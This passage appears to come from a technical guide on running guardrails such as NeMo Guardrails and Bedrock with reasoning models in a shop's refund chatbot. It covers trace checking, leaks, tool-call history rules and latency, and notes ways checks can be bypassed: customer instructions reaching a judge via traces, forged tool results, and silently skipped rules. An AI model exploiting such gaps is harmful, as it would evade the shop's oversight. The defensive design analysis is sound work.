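NVIDIA's prompt ends with a single question, whether to block the message. A shop would do better to ask separately whether the answer is bad and whether the reasoning trace is bad. The bot should not send a bad answer, but if only the trace is bad, the shop can discard the trace and still send the answer. With a single question, a judge model that follows its instructions literally may block a good answer because the reasoning contains an address.

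The three designs would handle the invented cases roughly as follows:

| Model output | Answer only | Trace checked like an answer | Both, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace names a forbidden topic to avoid it, and the answer is safe | Passes | Probably a false block | Should pass |
| Trace contains a home address, and the answer is safe | Passes, but the address leaks if anyone displays the trace | Can catch the address, but may block the answer too | Can catch the address and keep the answer |
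| Trace reveals a skipped identity check, and the answer gives the refund status | Passes wrongly | Catches it only if the check covers this rule | Best chance of catching it |

The labelled design has its own weaknesses. A trace is often an argument for the answer that follows, so a judge that reads "she has clearly proved who she is" may treat that claim as fact. The trace may also quote the customer, so instructions written by the customer can reach the judge. The prompt should therefore tell the judge to treat the trace as evidence and ignore any instructions in it.

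Whether traces are good evidence about answers is less certain. Li and colleagues argue that an unsafe trace makes an unsafe answer more likely, though a model may also correct itself and end with a safe answer. They support the argument with an equation:

```text
P(answer | question) =
  sum over all traces of
    P(answer | trace, question) × P(trace | question)
```

The equation is true, but it would also hold if the model ignored its trace when writing the answer, so it can't establish the link. The link is still plausible because the model generates the answer with the trace in its context.

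It is riskier to infer that an answer is harmless because the trace looks harmless, partly because the judge may have only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 4 models return such a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). The full text comes back encrypted, as AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains, so an output rail can't read it. Any design that uses the trace still needs to check the answer.

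### The settings that NVIDIA replaced

NVIDIA's first remedy for false blocks was a pair of settings. `remove_reasoning_traces` belonged to the model and was on by default. `apply_to_reasoning_traces` belonged to the output rails and was off by default. NVIDIA listed these outcomes:

| `remove_reasoning_traces` | `apply_to_reasoning_traces` | Internal tasks | Output rails check |
|---|---|---|---|
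| True | False | Toolkit removes traces that could interfere | The answer only |
| False | False | Traces stay where they don't affect the guardrails | The trace and the answer |
| True or false | True | Traces stay | The trace and the answer |

In the second row, the output rails check the traces even though the other setting is still false. A developer who turns off removal to keep the traces for debugging could easily miss this, and the false blocks could return.

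In the first row, removing the trace from the check didn't always remove it from the customer's screen. With a Nemotron model, a request that contained the system message "detailed thinking on" could still return the trace to the customer. The customer would then see reasoning that the output rail hadn't checked, along with the answer it had approved.

### What a custom rule can read now

Version 0.18.0 replaced both settings with the `BotThinking` event and the `bot_thinking` variable. NVIDIA shows how Colang rules, Python actions and judge prompts can read the variable. Adapted to the shop, a rule could look like this:

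```text
define bot refuse to respond
  "I'm sorry, I can't help with that here."

define flow check reasoning
  if $bot_thinking
    if "skip the identity check" in $bot_thinking
      bot refuse to respond
      stop
```

The developer then adds `check reasoning` to the list of output flows in the configuration file.

This rule can cause the same kind of false block. It stops the bot whether the trace contains "I could skip the identity check" or "I must not skip the identity check". NVIDIA's own examples search for words such as "confidential" and "sensitive", which a careful model might write while deciding what to leave out. NVIDIA presents these searches as teaching examples and tells developers not to copy them into production. Word searches work better for text that has no legitimate reason to appear in a trace, such as a secret key that should never have reached the model.

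The line `if $bot_thinking` skips the check if there is no trace. This is necessary because a model that doesn't reason could otherwise fail every check, but the rule also does nothing if the provider hides the trace. A developer who changes providers could lose the protection without seeing an error.

In the feature list of its current documentation, NVIDIA states that reasoning bypasses the output rails on both engines, LLMRails and IORails. This seems to contradict the account above, but the two are consistent if "bypasses" refers to the text a rail receives for checking, which by default is the final answer. The trace is in a separate variable, which a developer can write a rule to read.

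LLMRails checks only the answer by default, but a custom rule can still block a reply because of its reasoning trace. IORails has the same default but runs neither Colang flows nor custom Python actions, so it can't run the shop's rule.

NVIDIA recommends loading the toolkit through the `Guardrails` class, which picks the engine automatically. If a configuration contains something that IORails can't run, the class falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason. If the developer has required IORails, the unsupported configuration raises an error instead. A custom rule that reads the reasoning trace should therefore either run on LLMRails or raise an error.

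NVIDIA doesn't document whether IORails fills in `bot_thinking` when the developer only adds that variable to the prompt of the built-in self-check. If IORails doesn't fill it in, the condition in NVIDIA's example prompt leaves out the reasoning, and the judge receives only the answer, with no warning. Setting `use_iorails=False` avoids this risk.

The shop's refund flow forces the toolkit to use LLMRails. If the shop later drops its scripted flows and keeps only the output checks, it could switch engines without intending to.

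Dialogue rails also limit what the trace can reveal. When the script supplies the reply, as it does for `bot report refund status`, any reasoning from the call that labelled the customer's message explains the label, not the reply. NVIDIA describes `bot_thinking` as the reasoning behind a generated response and doesn't explain what it contains when the reply is scripted. A rule that reads the trace makes more sense for replies the model writes itself, such as the one about the zip.

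### Amazon Bedrock makes the same choice

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's guardrails filter user inputs and model responses but not reasoning content blocks, which hold the trace. The reply about the zip should therefore pass a Bedrock filter for legal topics, as long as the trace arrives in its own block. A home address in that block also passes through unfiltered.

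The filters also skip other text. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* has a table showing that guardrails evaluate message text but not tool results or the arguments of tool calls. The table doesn't list reasoning. If the shop's bot passes an email address to an order database through a tool call, the guardrail doesn't mask the address in that call.

A developer can still have Bedrock check the trace by sending it as ordinary text to `ApplyGuardrail`, which runs a guardrail without calling a model. But this is the second design again, so the trace about the lawsuit could fail the check. Using the call only to look for personal data would be safer, because context matters less there.

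Another Bedrock call, `InvokeGuardrailChecks`, could help with this. According to AWS's *Concepts*, a message can contain several blocks of text, and the results for sensitive information identify the block by number. A developer could put the trace in one block and the answer in another, then drop only the one that contains the address. AWS doesn't suggest this arrangement, so a shop would need to test it first.

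### Leaks through the chat window and the logs

Skipping the trace is a reasonable default if nobody outside the development team sees it. But NeMo Guardrails can return the unchecked trace to the application along with the checked answer. NVIDIA notes that if a developer calls the toolkit without generation options, it returns a single string with the trace in think tags followed by the answer. If a chat window prints this string, the customer sees reasoning that no output rail has checked.

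This may surprise developers, since NVIDIA moved traces out of the bot's message in version 0.18.0. The toolkit probably keeps the two apart while the rails run, then rejoins them for callers that expect a plain message. NVIDIA describes the same behaviour for IORails, whose structured response is clean while its plain message starts with the reasoning.

An application can keep the reasoning trace from the customer by passing generation options. The toolkit then returns the trace in `reasoning_content` and the answer in `response`, so the application can send only the answer. Hiding the tags in the browser isn't enough, because anyone who inspects the web page's traffic can still read the trace.

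A leaked trace could embarrass the shop or cause more serious harm. After reading an order record, a model might write, "The parcel went to 14 Mill Lane, so the refund is for the second jacket." After reading the internal returns policy, it might write, "Staff can refund orders under £20 without a return, but I shouldn't mention that." The answer doesn't need to include the address or the refund policy. NVIDIA warns that traces may contain sensitive information, though it doesn't estimate how often they do.

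Masking doesn't necessarily remove sensitive text from the reasoning trace. On IORails, the rails that mask or redact text work only on user and bot messages, so an address in the trace stays unmasked. The toolkit also keeps reasoning out of the history it sends back to the model, but this doesn't affect what the application displays or stores.

Logs need separate attention because they often capture text before the checks run or outside them. Both NVIDIA engines can record message content for monitoring. A developer should look through a few of these records for reasoning traces, then decide who may read the records and how long to keep them.

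Bedrock's logs show how a filter can protect the customer's screen and still leave the data elsewhere. If a shop turns on Bedrock's invocation logs, they contain blocked content as plain text, as AWS's *Create your guardrail* points out. The log's input field also keeps the customer's original request, even when the guardrail has masked part of it for the model, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information.)

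On Bedrock, "trace" also means the guardrail's report of what it detected. That report contains the names and email addresses that the guardrail masked, as well as the model's response before masking. AWS tells developers to treat the report as sensitive data and keep it out of their ordinary logs. A developer who removes the model's reasoning could still leak the same address through this report.

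### How well do specialized trace judges work?

A judge trained on reasoning could make fewer mistakes than a tool built to check answers. Li and colleagues trained two such judges, called ReasoningShield, from Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each reads a question and a reasoning trace, writes an analysis of the steps, and labels the trace safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Potentially harmful traces hint at a dangerous method without giving enough detail to carry it out.

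ReasoningShield's training set has 7,000 pairs, each made up of a question and a trace from one of four open-weight reasoning models. Three other language models labelled the pairs, and human experts settled the cases with no majority. ReasoningShield was first trained to imitate the analysis and verdict on the about 4,000 pairs where all three models agreed. It was then trained on the other pairs, about 3,000, to prefer an analysis that reached the right label over one that reached a wrong label.

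For the test set, three researchers labelled 2,200 examples themselves. The traces came from the four models used in training and four commercial ones that ReasoningShield had never seen. These are some of the F1 scores, with "potentially harmful" counted as unsafe:

| Judge | Traces from open-weight models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8% | 81.4% |
| ReasoningShield-1B | 89.4% | 77.7% |
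| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's prompt | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's prompt | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard 3's prompt | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |

ReasoningShield does very well for its size, but the table also shows that a better prompt can help a lot without any training. GPT-4o gained 11.8 points on one set and 14.6 on the other when given ReasoningShield's instructions, and Qwen2.5-72B with those instructions slightly beat ReasoningShield on the commercial traces. The instructions don't help every judge, though. Google's Gemma 3 fell from 81.6% to 73.7% on the open-weight traces and from 74.4% to 51.3% on the commercial ones when it used them.

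Li and colleagues also compared ReasoningShield with GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before they judge a question or an answer. Averaged over four groups of traces, ReasoningShield-1B scored 87.5% and the much larger GuardReasoner-8B scored 80.6%. This suggests that training on traces matters more than using a judge that reasons. But more than half of the gap comes from one group, whose questions came from AIR-Bench, a safety dataset that also supplied many of ReasoningShield's training questions. ReasoningShield-1B led by 15.8 points on that group and by an average of 3.9 points on the other three.

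These results probably don't carry over well to an ordinary support bot. The main reason is that harmful traces would be rare. In one breakdown, ReasoningShield-3B labelled 89.6% of safe traces and 98.9% of harmful ones correctly. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 messages and 10 of the traces are harmful:

```text
false alarms:     9,990 × 0.104 = about 1,039
correct alarms:      10 × 0.989 = about 10
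```

About 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. The real figure should be higher, because most of the test questions came from safety datasets, and a trace about a jacket is easier to recognize as safe. In a smaller check of 80 safe traces, ReasoningShield-3B never attributed a risk to harmless content. But even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of the shop's traces, it would raise about 10 false alarms for every correct one.

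The shop could count "potentially harmful" as safe. Li and colleagues tested this on ordinary answers from the WildGuard dataset, and precision rose from 83.0% to 96.4% while recall fell from 88.0% to 72.0%. That tradeoff may suit a shop, which loses customers through false blocks and rarely receives dangerous requests.

ReasoningShield's definition of harm is a bigger obstacle. It covers ten categories, including violence, fraud and cybersecurity. One category includes sharing personal data without permission, which seems close to the refund rule. But ReasoningShield receives only a single question and its reasoning trace, so it can't check whether the customer gave an email address two messages earlier. It also isn't trained on the shop's rule about legal topics, and Li and colleagues don't cover the misuse of tools, such as an order database.

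ReasoningShield is also slower than a simple guard model because it writes an analysis before its verdict. Li and colleagues measured 4.63 seconds per trace for the 1B model and 0.18 seconds for Llama Guard 3. They used a basic software library and expect much higher throughput with vLLM.

For the refund rule, the shop would be better off with a separate judge prompt that contains the answer, the trace and the current value of `$identity_verified`. A plain condition in the script is even more reliable because it doesn't depend on a judge noticing that the value is false. The shop could start by logging the judge's verdicts on traces without blocking anything. If most of the replies it flags are like the one about the zip, the shop should not use the trace to decide what to block.

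## What happens to the reasoning in later turns and between tool calls?

When the customer writes again, the shop has to decide what to do with the earlier reasoning trace, even if it never uses traces to block replies. A model keeps no state between calls, so the application normally resends the conversation each time, with or without the earlier reasoning. In a plain chat, either choice usually works. Once the model calls tools, several providers reject a request if the reasoning is missing, and Anthropic can also reject one if the messages before the reasoning have changed. Many guardrails work by changing messages, so they can trigger that second kind of rejection.

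### One question can produce several messages

In the shop's script, the flow itself runs `check_order_email`. In other bots, the model chooses whether to call a function. The application sends a list of tools with the conversation, and the model can respond with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs the function and returns the result in a new request. The model then answers the customer or calls another tool.

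DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* includes an example of such a run. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs the date and calls `get_date`, reasons again and calls `get_weather`, then reasons a third time and writes the forecast. One question produces three model responses, each with its own reasoning trace, and two tool results.

Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a whole tool-use sequence as a single assistant turn, although it takes several requests. Not every model reasons at each step, so missing reasoning between tool calls is not necessarily a fault. In a comparison in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a model without "interleaved thinking" reasons once, makes two tool calls and answers with no further reasoning trace.

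A flow written as alternating user and bot messages has no way to represent these steps. The model writes the tool call, but the customer shouldn't see it. The shop's software returns the tool result, which Anthropic's API puts in a message with the user role. A guardrail that treats every user-role message as something the customer typed could send `{"match": true}` to the intent-labelling task.

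### Should the history include the trace?

The obvious cost of keeping traces is length. Suppose a conversation has ten customer messages, no tool calls, and a 600-token trace for each reply:

```text
old reasoning in the tenth request:   9 × 600 = 5,400 tokens
old reasoning in all ten requests:    (0 + 1 + ... + 9) × 600 = 27,000 tokens
```

This is a modest case, since OpenAI says the reasoning for one response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Caching can make the repeated text cheaper, but that text still takes up room in the context window, the total amount of text a model can handle at once.

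Old traces can also interfere with intent labelling. The trace for the customer message "Where's my money? I'm sam@example.com" includes the rejected label `provide order email`. If that trace stays in the history, the next labelling prompt contains the rejected label close to a real customer message. Because the prompt uses examples to show how to label messages, the model could copy the rejected label, or copy the prose around it instead of writing a label. It is unclear how often this would happen.

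Dropping a trace in the middle of a tool call removes the model's working state. The trace might contain a plan such as "Check the address first. If it doesn't match, ask for the order number before giving up." Without it, the context shows the tool call but not the planned next step. The model can often work out the next step again, but this uses more tokens and may produce a different plan. OpenAI argues in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that access to earlier reasoning gives the best results at the lowest cost. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI is writing about its own product.

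The shop can use different histories for different calls. An application could keep a short history without reasoning, which works best for the labelling task, and the full list of messages, which the main model needs during a tool call.

### What the providers require

DeepSeek's API ignores old reasoning if the model called no tool. After a tool call, the application must return the `reasoning_content` field in all later turns, including those that follow the customer's next message. If the field is missing, the API returns error 400. DeepSeek also states the rule more broadly, for any request that includes a list of tools, so it's safest to return the field whenever the bot has tools. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets nearly the same rule for the company's MiMo models, because missing reasoning leaves the model with an incomplete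 context.

Anthropic requires applications to return Claude's thinking blocks complete and unmodified until the tool-using turn ends. After that, applications may leave them out, though Anthropic recommends sending everything back and letting the API filter it. Code that copies only blocks of type `thinking` can fail because it omits the `redacted_thinking` blocks, which contain encrypted reasoning that Anthropic has withheld for safety reasons.

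OpenAI "highly recommends" returning reasoning items with function calls and leaving everything since the last user message unchanged. Omitting a reasoning item can cause an error. *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, discusses one that says a function call arrived "without its required 'reasoning' item". For gpt-oss, whose raw reasoning is available to anyone who runs the model, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the reasoning after a final answer but keep it while a tool call is pending.

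| Model or API | During a tool call | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Return the reasoning, or the request fails | Keep returning it if the turn used a tool |
| Claude | Return it complete and unmodified | Optional, but Anthropic recommends it |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Return it; developers report errors without it | Optional; the model's settings decide whether it is used |
| gpt-oss | Keep it | Drop it |

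No single rule for handling past reasoning suits every model, since DeepSeek requires developers to keep the reasoning in the history after the final answer, while gpt-oss developers should remove it. Newer models also tend to use more of their old reasoning. GPT-5.6 uses available reasoning from earlier turns by default, whereas OpenAI's earlier models used only the current turn's. Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and says that keeping the reasoning blocks doesn't hurt performance.

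### The identity check before and after a guardrail

Both NeMo Guardrails engines leave reasoning out of the history, which is the right choice for intent labelling. Leaving it out could break the conversation during tool calls, because NVIDIA documents no exception for a call that hasn't yet returned a result.

Suppose the shop replaces its script with two tools, `check_order_email` and `look_up_refund`, and uses a DeepSeek model. The customer asks about the refund and gives an email address. This is the message list for the whole turn, with and without a guardrail that removes reasoning:

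| Message | Before the guardrail | After the guardrail | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer | Refund question and email address | The same | None |
| 2. Model | Reasoning, then `check_order_email` as `call_1` | `call_1` only | Invalid, and the plan is lost |
| 3. Tool | The address matches, for `call_1` | The same | None |
| 4. Model | Reasoning, then `look_up_refund` as `call_2` | `call_2` only | Invalid |
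| 5. Tool | Refund sent on Tuesday, for `call_2` | The same | None |
| 6. Model | Reasoning, then the answer | The answer only | Invalid in later turns |

The conversation wouldn't reach message 4. The application sends messages 1 to 3 together, and DeepSeek rejects them because message 2 has no reasoning. The customer gets an error despite giving the right address.

This example is invented, but a developer reported the same error in *Missing `reasoning_content` field*, a post on LangChain's forum. The developer's history contained a call to an addition tool, and DeepSeek returned error 400 with a message that the field was missing at message index 2. LiteLLM is a library that gives many models a common interface, and its documentation page *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* warns of a similar error with Claude when a client uses OpenAI's message format.

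Adding `reasoning_content` to message 2 before sending it through NeMo Guardrails may not fix this. NVIDIA doesn't document whether the engines forward the field, and since version 0.24.0 the toolkit's server has rejected messages with unexpected fields. If `reasoning_content` counts as unexpected, the server will reject the shop's message for including a field that DeepSeek requires.

The reverse problem can also occur. IORails stores no conversation, so the application has to keep the message list. If the application calls IORails without generation options and saves the plain message unchanged, the stored answer will include the reasoning. NVIDIA doesn't explain whether IORails removes the trace when the application sends the message back. If the trace remains, DeepSeek may reject the message. ClawHub's *DeepSeek V4 Reasoning Bug*, an unofficial troubleshooting page, reports that merging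 reasoning into the answer text still causes error 400. The structured response described in NVIDIA's *Generation Options* avoids this problem.

A guardrail that reduces the history to user and bot lines would keep only message 1 and the answer in message 6. The request would probably still succeed, but the record of the identity check would be lost. If the customer then asks about another order, the history will show that the bot gave out a refund status, but not that it checked anything first. A bot with tools therefore also needs a variable like `$identity_verified`, which stores this fact outside the message list in the original script.

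### Masking, rewriting and deleting

Masking can break the identity check even if the reasoning stays in place. If an input rail replaces sam@example.com with a placeholder, the model passes the placeholder to `check_order_email` and the check fails. The shop's software could put the real address back just before the function runs, so the model never needs to see it.

Anthropic has the strictest rules on changing the history. On its newest models, the API checks that the system prompt, the tools and the messages before a thinking block are the same as when the model wrote that block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the check is meant to stop anyone from replaying reasoning under different and possibly hostile instructions. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after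 31 August 2026.

By default, a mismatch causes error 400. A developer can instead set `drop_block`, which removes the failing thinking block and every later one, even if a tool call is still waiting for its result. The request then succeeds, but with less reasoning than the application sent. Companies that resell access may not handle the error for the developer. For example, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, forwards the error and leaves the developer to set `drop_block`.

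Masking is compatible with this check if the application masks each message once, before the first request, and stores the masked version. If the guardrail masks only the newest message and the application stores the original, a card number masked in one turn appears unmasked in the history on the next. This changes the text before the thinking block and lets the model read the number. IORails could also let the model read the number if its masking rails cover only the latest user and bot messages, but NVIDIA doesn't make clear whether they do.

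An output rail that replaces a bad answer with a refusal should cause no mismatch if the application makes the replacement immediately and keeps the refusal in all later turns. The thinking block comes before the answer, so the replacement changes nothing before that block. Deleting the exchange three turns later would invalidate all the thinking after it.

Other guardrail habits fail for the same reason:

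- A guardrail may rewrite the system prompt every turn, for instance to record that the customer has passed the identity check. Anthropic's alternative is to leave the system prompt alone and append a new system message at the point where the fact becomes true.

- It may add a reminder such as "verify identity first" and delete it on the next request. Anthropic offers system messages that expire by themselves but stay in the list.

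- It may hide `look_up_refund` until the customer has passed the check, then add it to the tool list. The shop can instead declare the tool at the start with its loading deferred, and make it available later with a `tool_addition` block.

- It may delete the oldest turns to save space. The simplest safe method is to summarize the whole conversation in one message and carry no old thinking over, but not while a tool call is pending.

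This check should not affect the toolkit's own intent prompts, even though they change with every message, because they contain no thinking blocks for the API to compare.

### Replies that the model didn't write

When the refund flow supplies "Which email address did you use for the order?", the next model call includes an assistant message with no accompanying reasoning. This could confuse a model trained to reason before each answer.

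Neither the providers' documentation nor NVIDIA's reports a test of this. Some indirect evidence suggests that the missing trace does little harm. Many reasoning models never see the traces of their past answers in ordinary chat, because the provider or the chat template drops them, so a scripted reply reaches these models in the same form as any other past answer. Anthropic's API also accepts assistant turns without thinking in its adaptive mode, where the model decides whether to reason.

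The argument is weaker for models that keep old reasoning. Suppose a trace ends with "I'll ask for the order number", but an output flow discards the model's reply and asks for an email address. The next call then includes a plan and a message that don't match. The model might ignore the mismatch or ask for the order number anyway. The shop could avoid this by dropping the trace of any reply the customer never received, unless the provider requires that trace.

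Some formats cause problems for scripted answers. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 support only an older, manual thinking mode, in which the final assistant turn must start with a thinking block. The application can't write one, because each block carries an encrypted signature. Since Anthropic lets developers omit thinking from finished turns, this rule probably matters only if the script interrupts a tool call. With DeepSeek, a scripted answer after a tool call lacks the `reasoning_content` field that the API requires. ClawHub reports that an empty field is enough, but DeepSeek doesn't document this and could change it.

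OpenAI attaches a `phase` field to assistant messages to mark them as commentary or as a final answer. It warns that dropping the field can degrade performance on gpt-5.3-codex and later models. A scripted reply has no phase unless the developer adds one, so the shop should mark its own finished replies as `final_answer`.

A script can also run a tool by itself, as the refund flow does. A system message stating that the address matched records this more accurately than a tool call attributed to the model, which never made the call and produced no reasoning for it. The system message also avoids the pairing rules.

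### What the tool checks cover

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes two rails for tool traffic in NeMo Guardrails. Both run locally without an extra model call and block the request if they find an error.

Tool-call validation runs after the model responds. The call must name a tool the developer has declared, and its arguments must fit the tool's JSON Schema, a formal description of the fields the tool accepts. If `check_order_email` requires an `email` field and the model leaves it out, the rail blocks the call. A tool declared without parameters must receive no arguments.

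Tool-result validation runs when the application sends a result back. The result must carry the ID of an earlier tool call, name the same tool, and contain text or a list of content blocks. No two results in a turn may share an ID. If a guardrail deletes message 2 from the refund conversation but keeps message 3, tool-result validation blocks the request because the result no longer matches any call.

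Neither rail enforces the refund rule, because the rails check each call separately and don't check the order of the calls. If the model skips the identity check and calls `look_up_refund` straight away, the call still passes if its arguments are valid, since the tool is on the list.

NVIDIA notes that the ID check tests consistency within one request but doesn't prove where a result came from. If the shop's web page sent the whole message list from the customer's browser, a customer could invent a call to `check_order_email` and a matching result, and the model would see a passed identity check. To prevent this, the shop should build the list on its own server. The rail also doesn't check the content of a result, so a home address or a hostile instruction in an order note reaches the model.

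The rails accept only the message format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, which rules out the native formats of Anthropic, Gemini and Bedrock as well as OpenAI's newer Responses API. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about which engines run them. The feature list marks tool validation as supported on both engines, but the tool-calling guide limits these two rails to IORails, which it describes as experimental. The guide is more specific, and it mentions a separate tool integration for LLMRails, which may be what the feature list refers to. If the guide is right, a shop that keeps its Colang refund flow can't use these rails in the same configuration. Even a typo in a rail's name can trigger the automatic fallback to LLMRails, and then neither rail runs.

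The refund rule is safest inside the function. `look_up_refund` can be written to return data only if the shop's own server has recorded a successful identity check for this conversation. The rule then holds even if the model forgets its plan, the guardrail removes the plan, or a customer forges the result.

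## How much delay does reasoning add to a guarded turn?

An identity check inside `look_up_refund` is an ordinary database lookup and takes very little time. The customer mostly waits for model calls, and a simple formula is enough to estimate that wait:

```text
time of a turn =
  sum over all calls made one after another of
    waiting time + generated tokens / tokens per second
```

The waiting time includes network delay, any queueing at the server, and the time the model takes to read the prompt. The generated tokens include the reasoning trace, even if the provider hides it.

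Suppose the shop's model generates 80 tokens a second, and ignore the waiting time. For "Can I swap the jacket for a larger size?", the label and the next step take 20 tokens each and the reply takes 150. An 800-token trace adds 10 seconds to each call that reasons:

| Calls that reason | Label | Next step | Reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 1.9 s | 2.4 s |
| The reply only | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 11.9 s | 12.4 s |
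| All three | 10.25 s | 10.25 s | 11.9 s | 32.4 s |

Including the waiting time wouldn't change much. Answering NVIDIA's question about the capital of France took 1.8 seconds over three calls, including waiting, and three such reasoning traces would raise that to 31.8 seconds.

Dialogue rails multiply the delay from reasoning because every call produces its own trace. In the last row, the model generates 2,590 tokens, of which the customer reads 150. A plain refund request takes less time overall, but reasoning slows it by a larger factor. Its single labelling call goes from 0.25 to 10.25 seconds, and then the customer receives a sentence the developer wrote in advance.

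Dialogue rails were already slow before reasoning models, so NVIDIA added the `single_call` option in version 0.6.0 to reduce the delay. With a reasoning model, this option would cut the processing of the jacket message to one reasoning trace and 12.4 seconds, if the toolkit can parse the combined output. If it can't, the `fallback_to_multiple_calls` setting presumably makes the toolkit start again with separate calls, and the customer waits 44.8 seconds in total.

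A developer can take real token counts for the formula from the toolkit's log, which lists the completion tokens for each rail task, as NVIDIA's *Streaming Responses* shows. If the provider counts reasoning as completion tokens, 800 completion tokens for a short label are a clear sign of a reasoning trace. The waiting time depends on traffic, so measuring it requires a load test.

### What can streaming hide?

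Streaming sends a reply to the customer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. The customer can start reading earlier, although the model doesn't finish any sooner.

Streaming the label or the next step saves no time, because the toolkit needs each of them complete before it can continue. The reply can stream, but only after its reasoning trace ends. If all three calls reason, the customer sees nothing for 30.5 seconds, and the reply then streams over the last 1.9 seconds. If only the reply reasons, the customer waits 10.5 seconds before seeing any text.

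Some applications show the model's reasoning while the user waits for the answer. TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web applications, has a chat component that streams the model's thinking into a box above the answer. The box stays empty for models that don't return their thinking. Showing the reasoning would also expose the shop's customers to unchecked text, so a fixed message such as "Looking into that for you" is safer.

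Output rails add further delay. By default, NeMo Guardrails waits for the whole reply and checks it before sending it, according to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*. With streaming switched on for output rails, it collects the reply in chunks and checks each chunk together with the end of the previous one. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives defaults of 200 tokens for a chunk and 50 for the overlap. The overlap lets a rail read a sentence that crosses the boundary between chunks.

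The shop's 150-token reply is too short to fill a default chunk, so the buffer holds the text until the stream ends, as NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer* describes. The customer would see the first word after 12.4 seconds, the same as without streaming. With 50-token chunks, the first text could arrive after about 11.1 seconds, but the reply would need three checks instead of one.

The `stream_first` setting is on by default, so the toolkit sends each chunk to the customer before checking it. If a rail then blocks the chunk, the stream ends with an error, but the customer has already read the text. "Your refund went out on Tuesday" fits into one chunk, so `stream_first` should be off for a rule like the shop's. The toolkit then checks each chunk before sending it, which delays the first text by the length of one check.

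According to NVIDIA's blog post, this setting lets tokens reach the user immediately while the buffer fills in the background, but according to its current guide, the user receives nothing until the buffer is full. The guide probably describes recent versions more accurately, though a developer can check which is correct by streaming a short reply.

A safeguard can also run inside the model's own generation instead of checking finished chunks. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that one such system added about 12% to the total time of a request. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token took 127 milliseconds instead of 104. The added time is small for an ordinary reply, but it grows with the length of the reasoning trace. If such a safeguard also ran during the reasoning, it would add about 1.4 seconds to the shop's 11.9-second reply.

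### Running checks at the same time

Suppose the shop has three input checks that take 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 seconds. They take 1.2 seconds if run one after another and 0.5 seconds if run in parallel, where the wait also ends as soon as any check blocks. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends running checks in parallel when they are independent and spend their time waiting for a model or another outside service. Checks that keep the processor busy may not get any faster.

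The three dialogue tasks still have to run in sequence. Rails that rewrite text should too, because if one rail masks a card number while another reads the message, the second may read either version. NVIDIA warns developers using LLMRails about such errors and tells them to run these rails in sequence. IORails does this automatically, and if even one rail rewrites text, it runs both the input and the output checks one by one.

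Speculative generation starts the main model at the same time as the input checks. If the checks finish first and find a problem, the engine cancels the main model's call and sends a refusal. If they find nothing, it waits for the reply. If the main model finishes first, the engine holds the reply until the checks are done. The output rails then run on any reply that passes the input checks.

Running the input check and the main model in parallel saves the shorter of their two times. If the check takes half a second and the main model takes 11.9 seconds, the customer saves half a second, about 4% of the wait. Running them in parallel is more worthwhile when the check is slow, for instance because the guard model also reasons.

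The model wastes some generation on unsafe messages. In an example from NVIDIA, 2% of requests are unsafe, and the replies to them are discarded. With a reasoning model, the waste may be smaller than this suggests. The shop's model has written only 40 tokens of its trace after half a second, so cancelling the call then saves nearly all of the output, as long as the model's server actually stops generating.

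These are the conditions in NeMo Guardrails:

| Technique | Engine | What disables or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming with output checks | Both | Off unless the developer enables it; parallel checks of streamed chunks need LLMRails |
| Parallel rails | Both | IORails ignores the setting if any rail rewrites text |
| Speculative generation | IORails only | Streaming requests; any input rail that rewrites text |

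The refund script needs LLMRails, so the shop can't use speculative generation. Even if it dropped the script and moved to IORails, its card-number mask would disable the feature, and the engine would log a warning.

A shop with neither a script nor a mask would have to choose between streaming and speculative generation for each request. In the example, streaming in 50-token chunks makes the first text appear about 1.25 seconds sooner, and speculative generation makes it appear half a second sooner. Streaming saves more time unless the input check takes longer than 1.25 seconds.

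NVIDIA has published vendor timings for its guardrails. *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that the first layer of guardrails adds about half a second on average and raises the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further layers bring detection close to 99% with little extra delay. NVIDIA's product page also gives a delay of about half a second for up to five guardrails running in parallel.

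The engine itself can take longer than that under load. tgasser-nv (2026) measured this in *chore(iorails): Increase work queue concurrency and depth*, a change to NVIDIA's code, by replacing the models with stand-ins with fixed response times. The input check took 0.5 seconds, the main model 4 seconds and the output check 0.5 seconds, so no request could finish in under 5 seconds. With 32 requests running at once, LLMRails added a median of 1,063 milliseconds to that minimum and IORails added 38.

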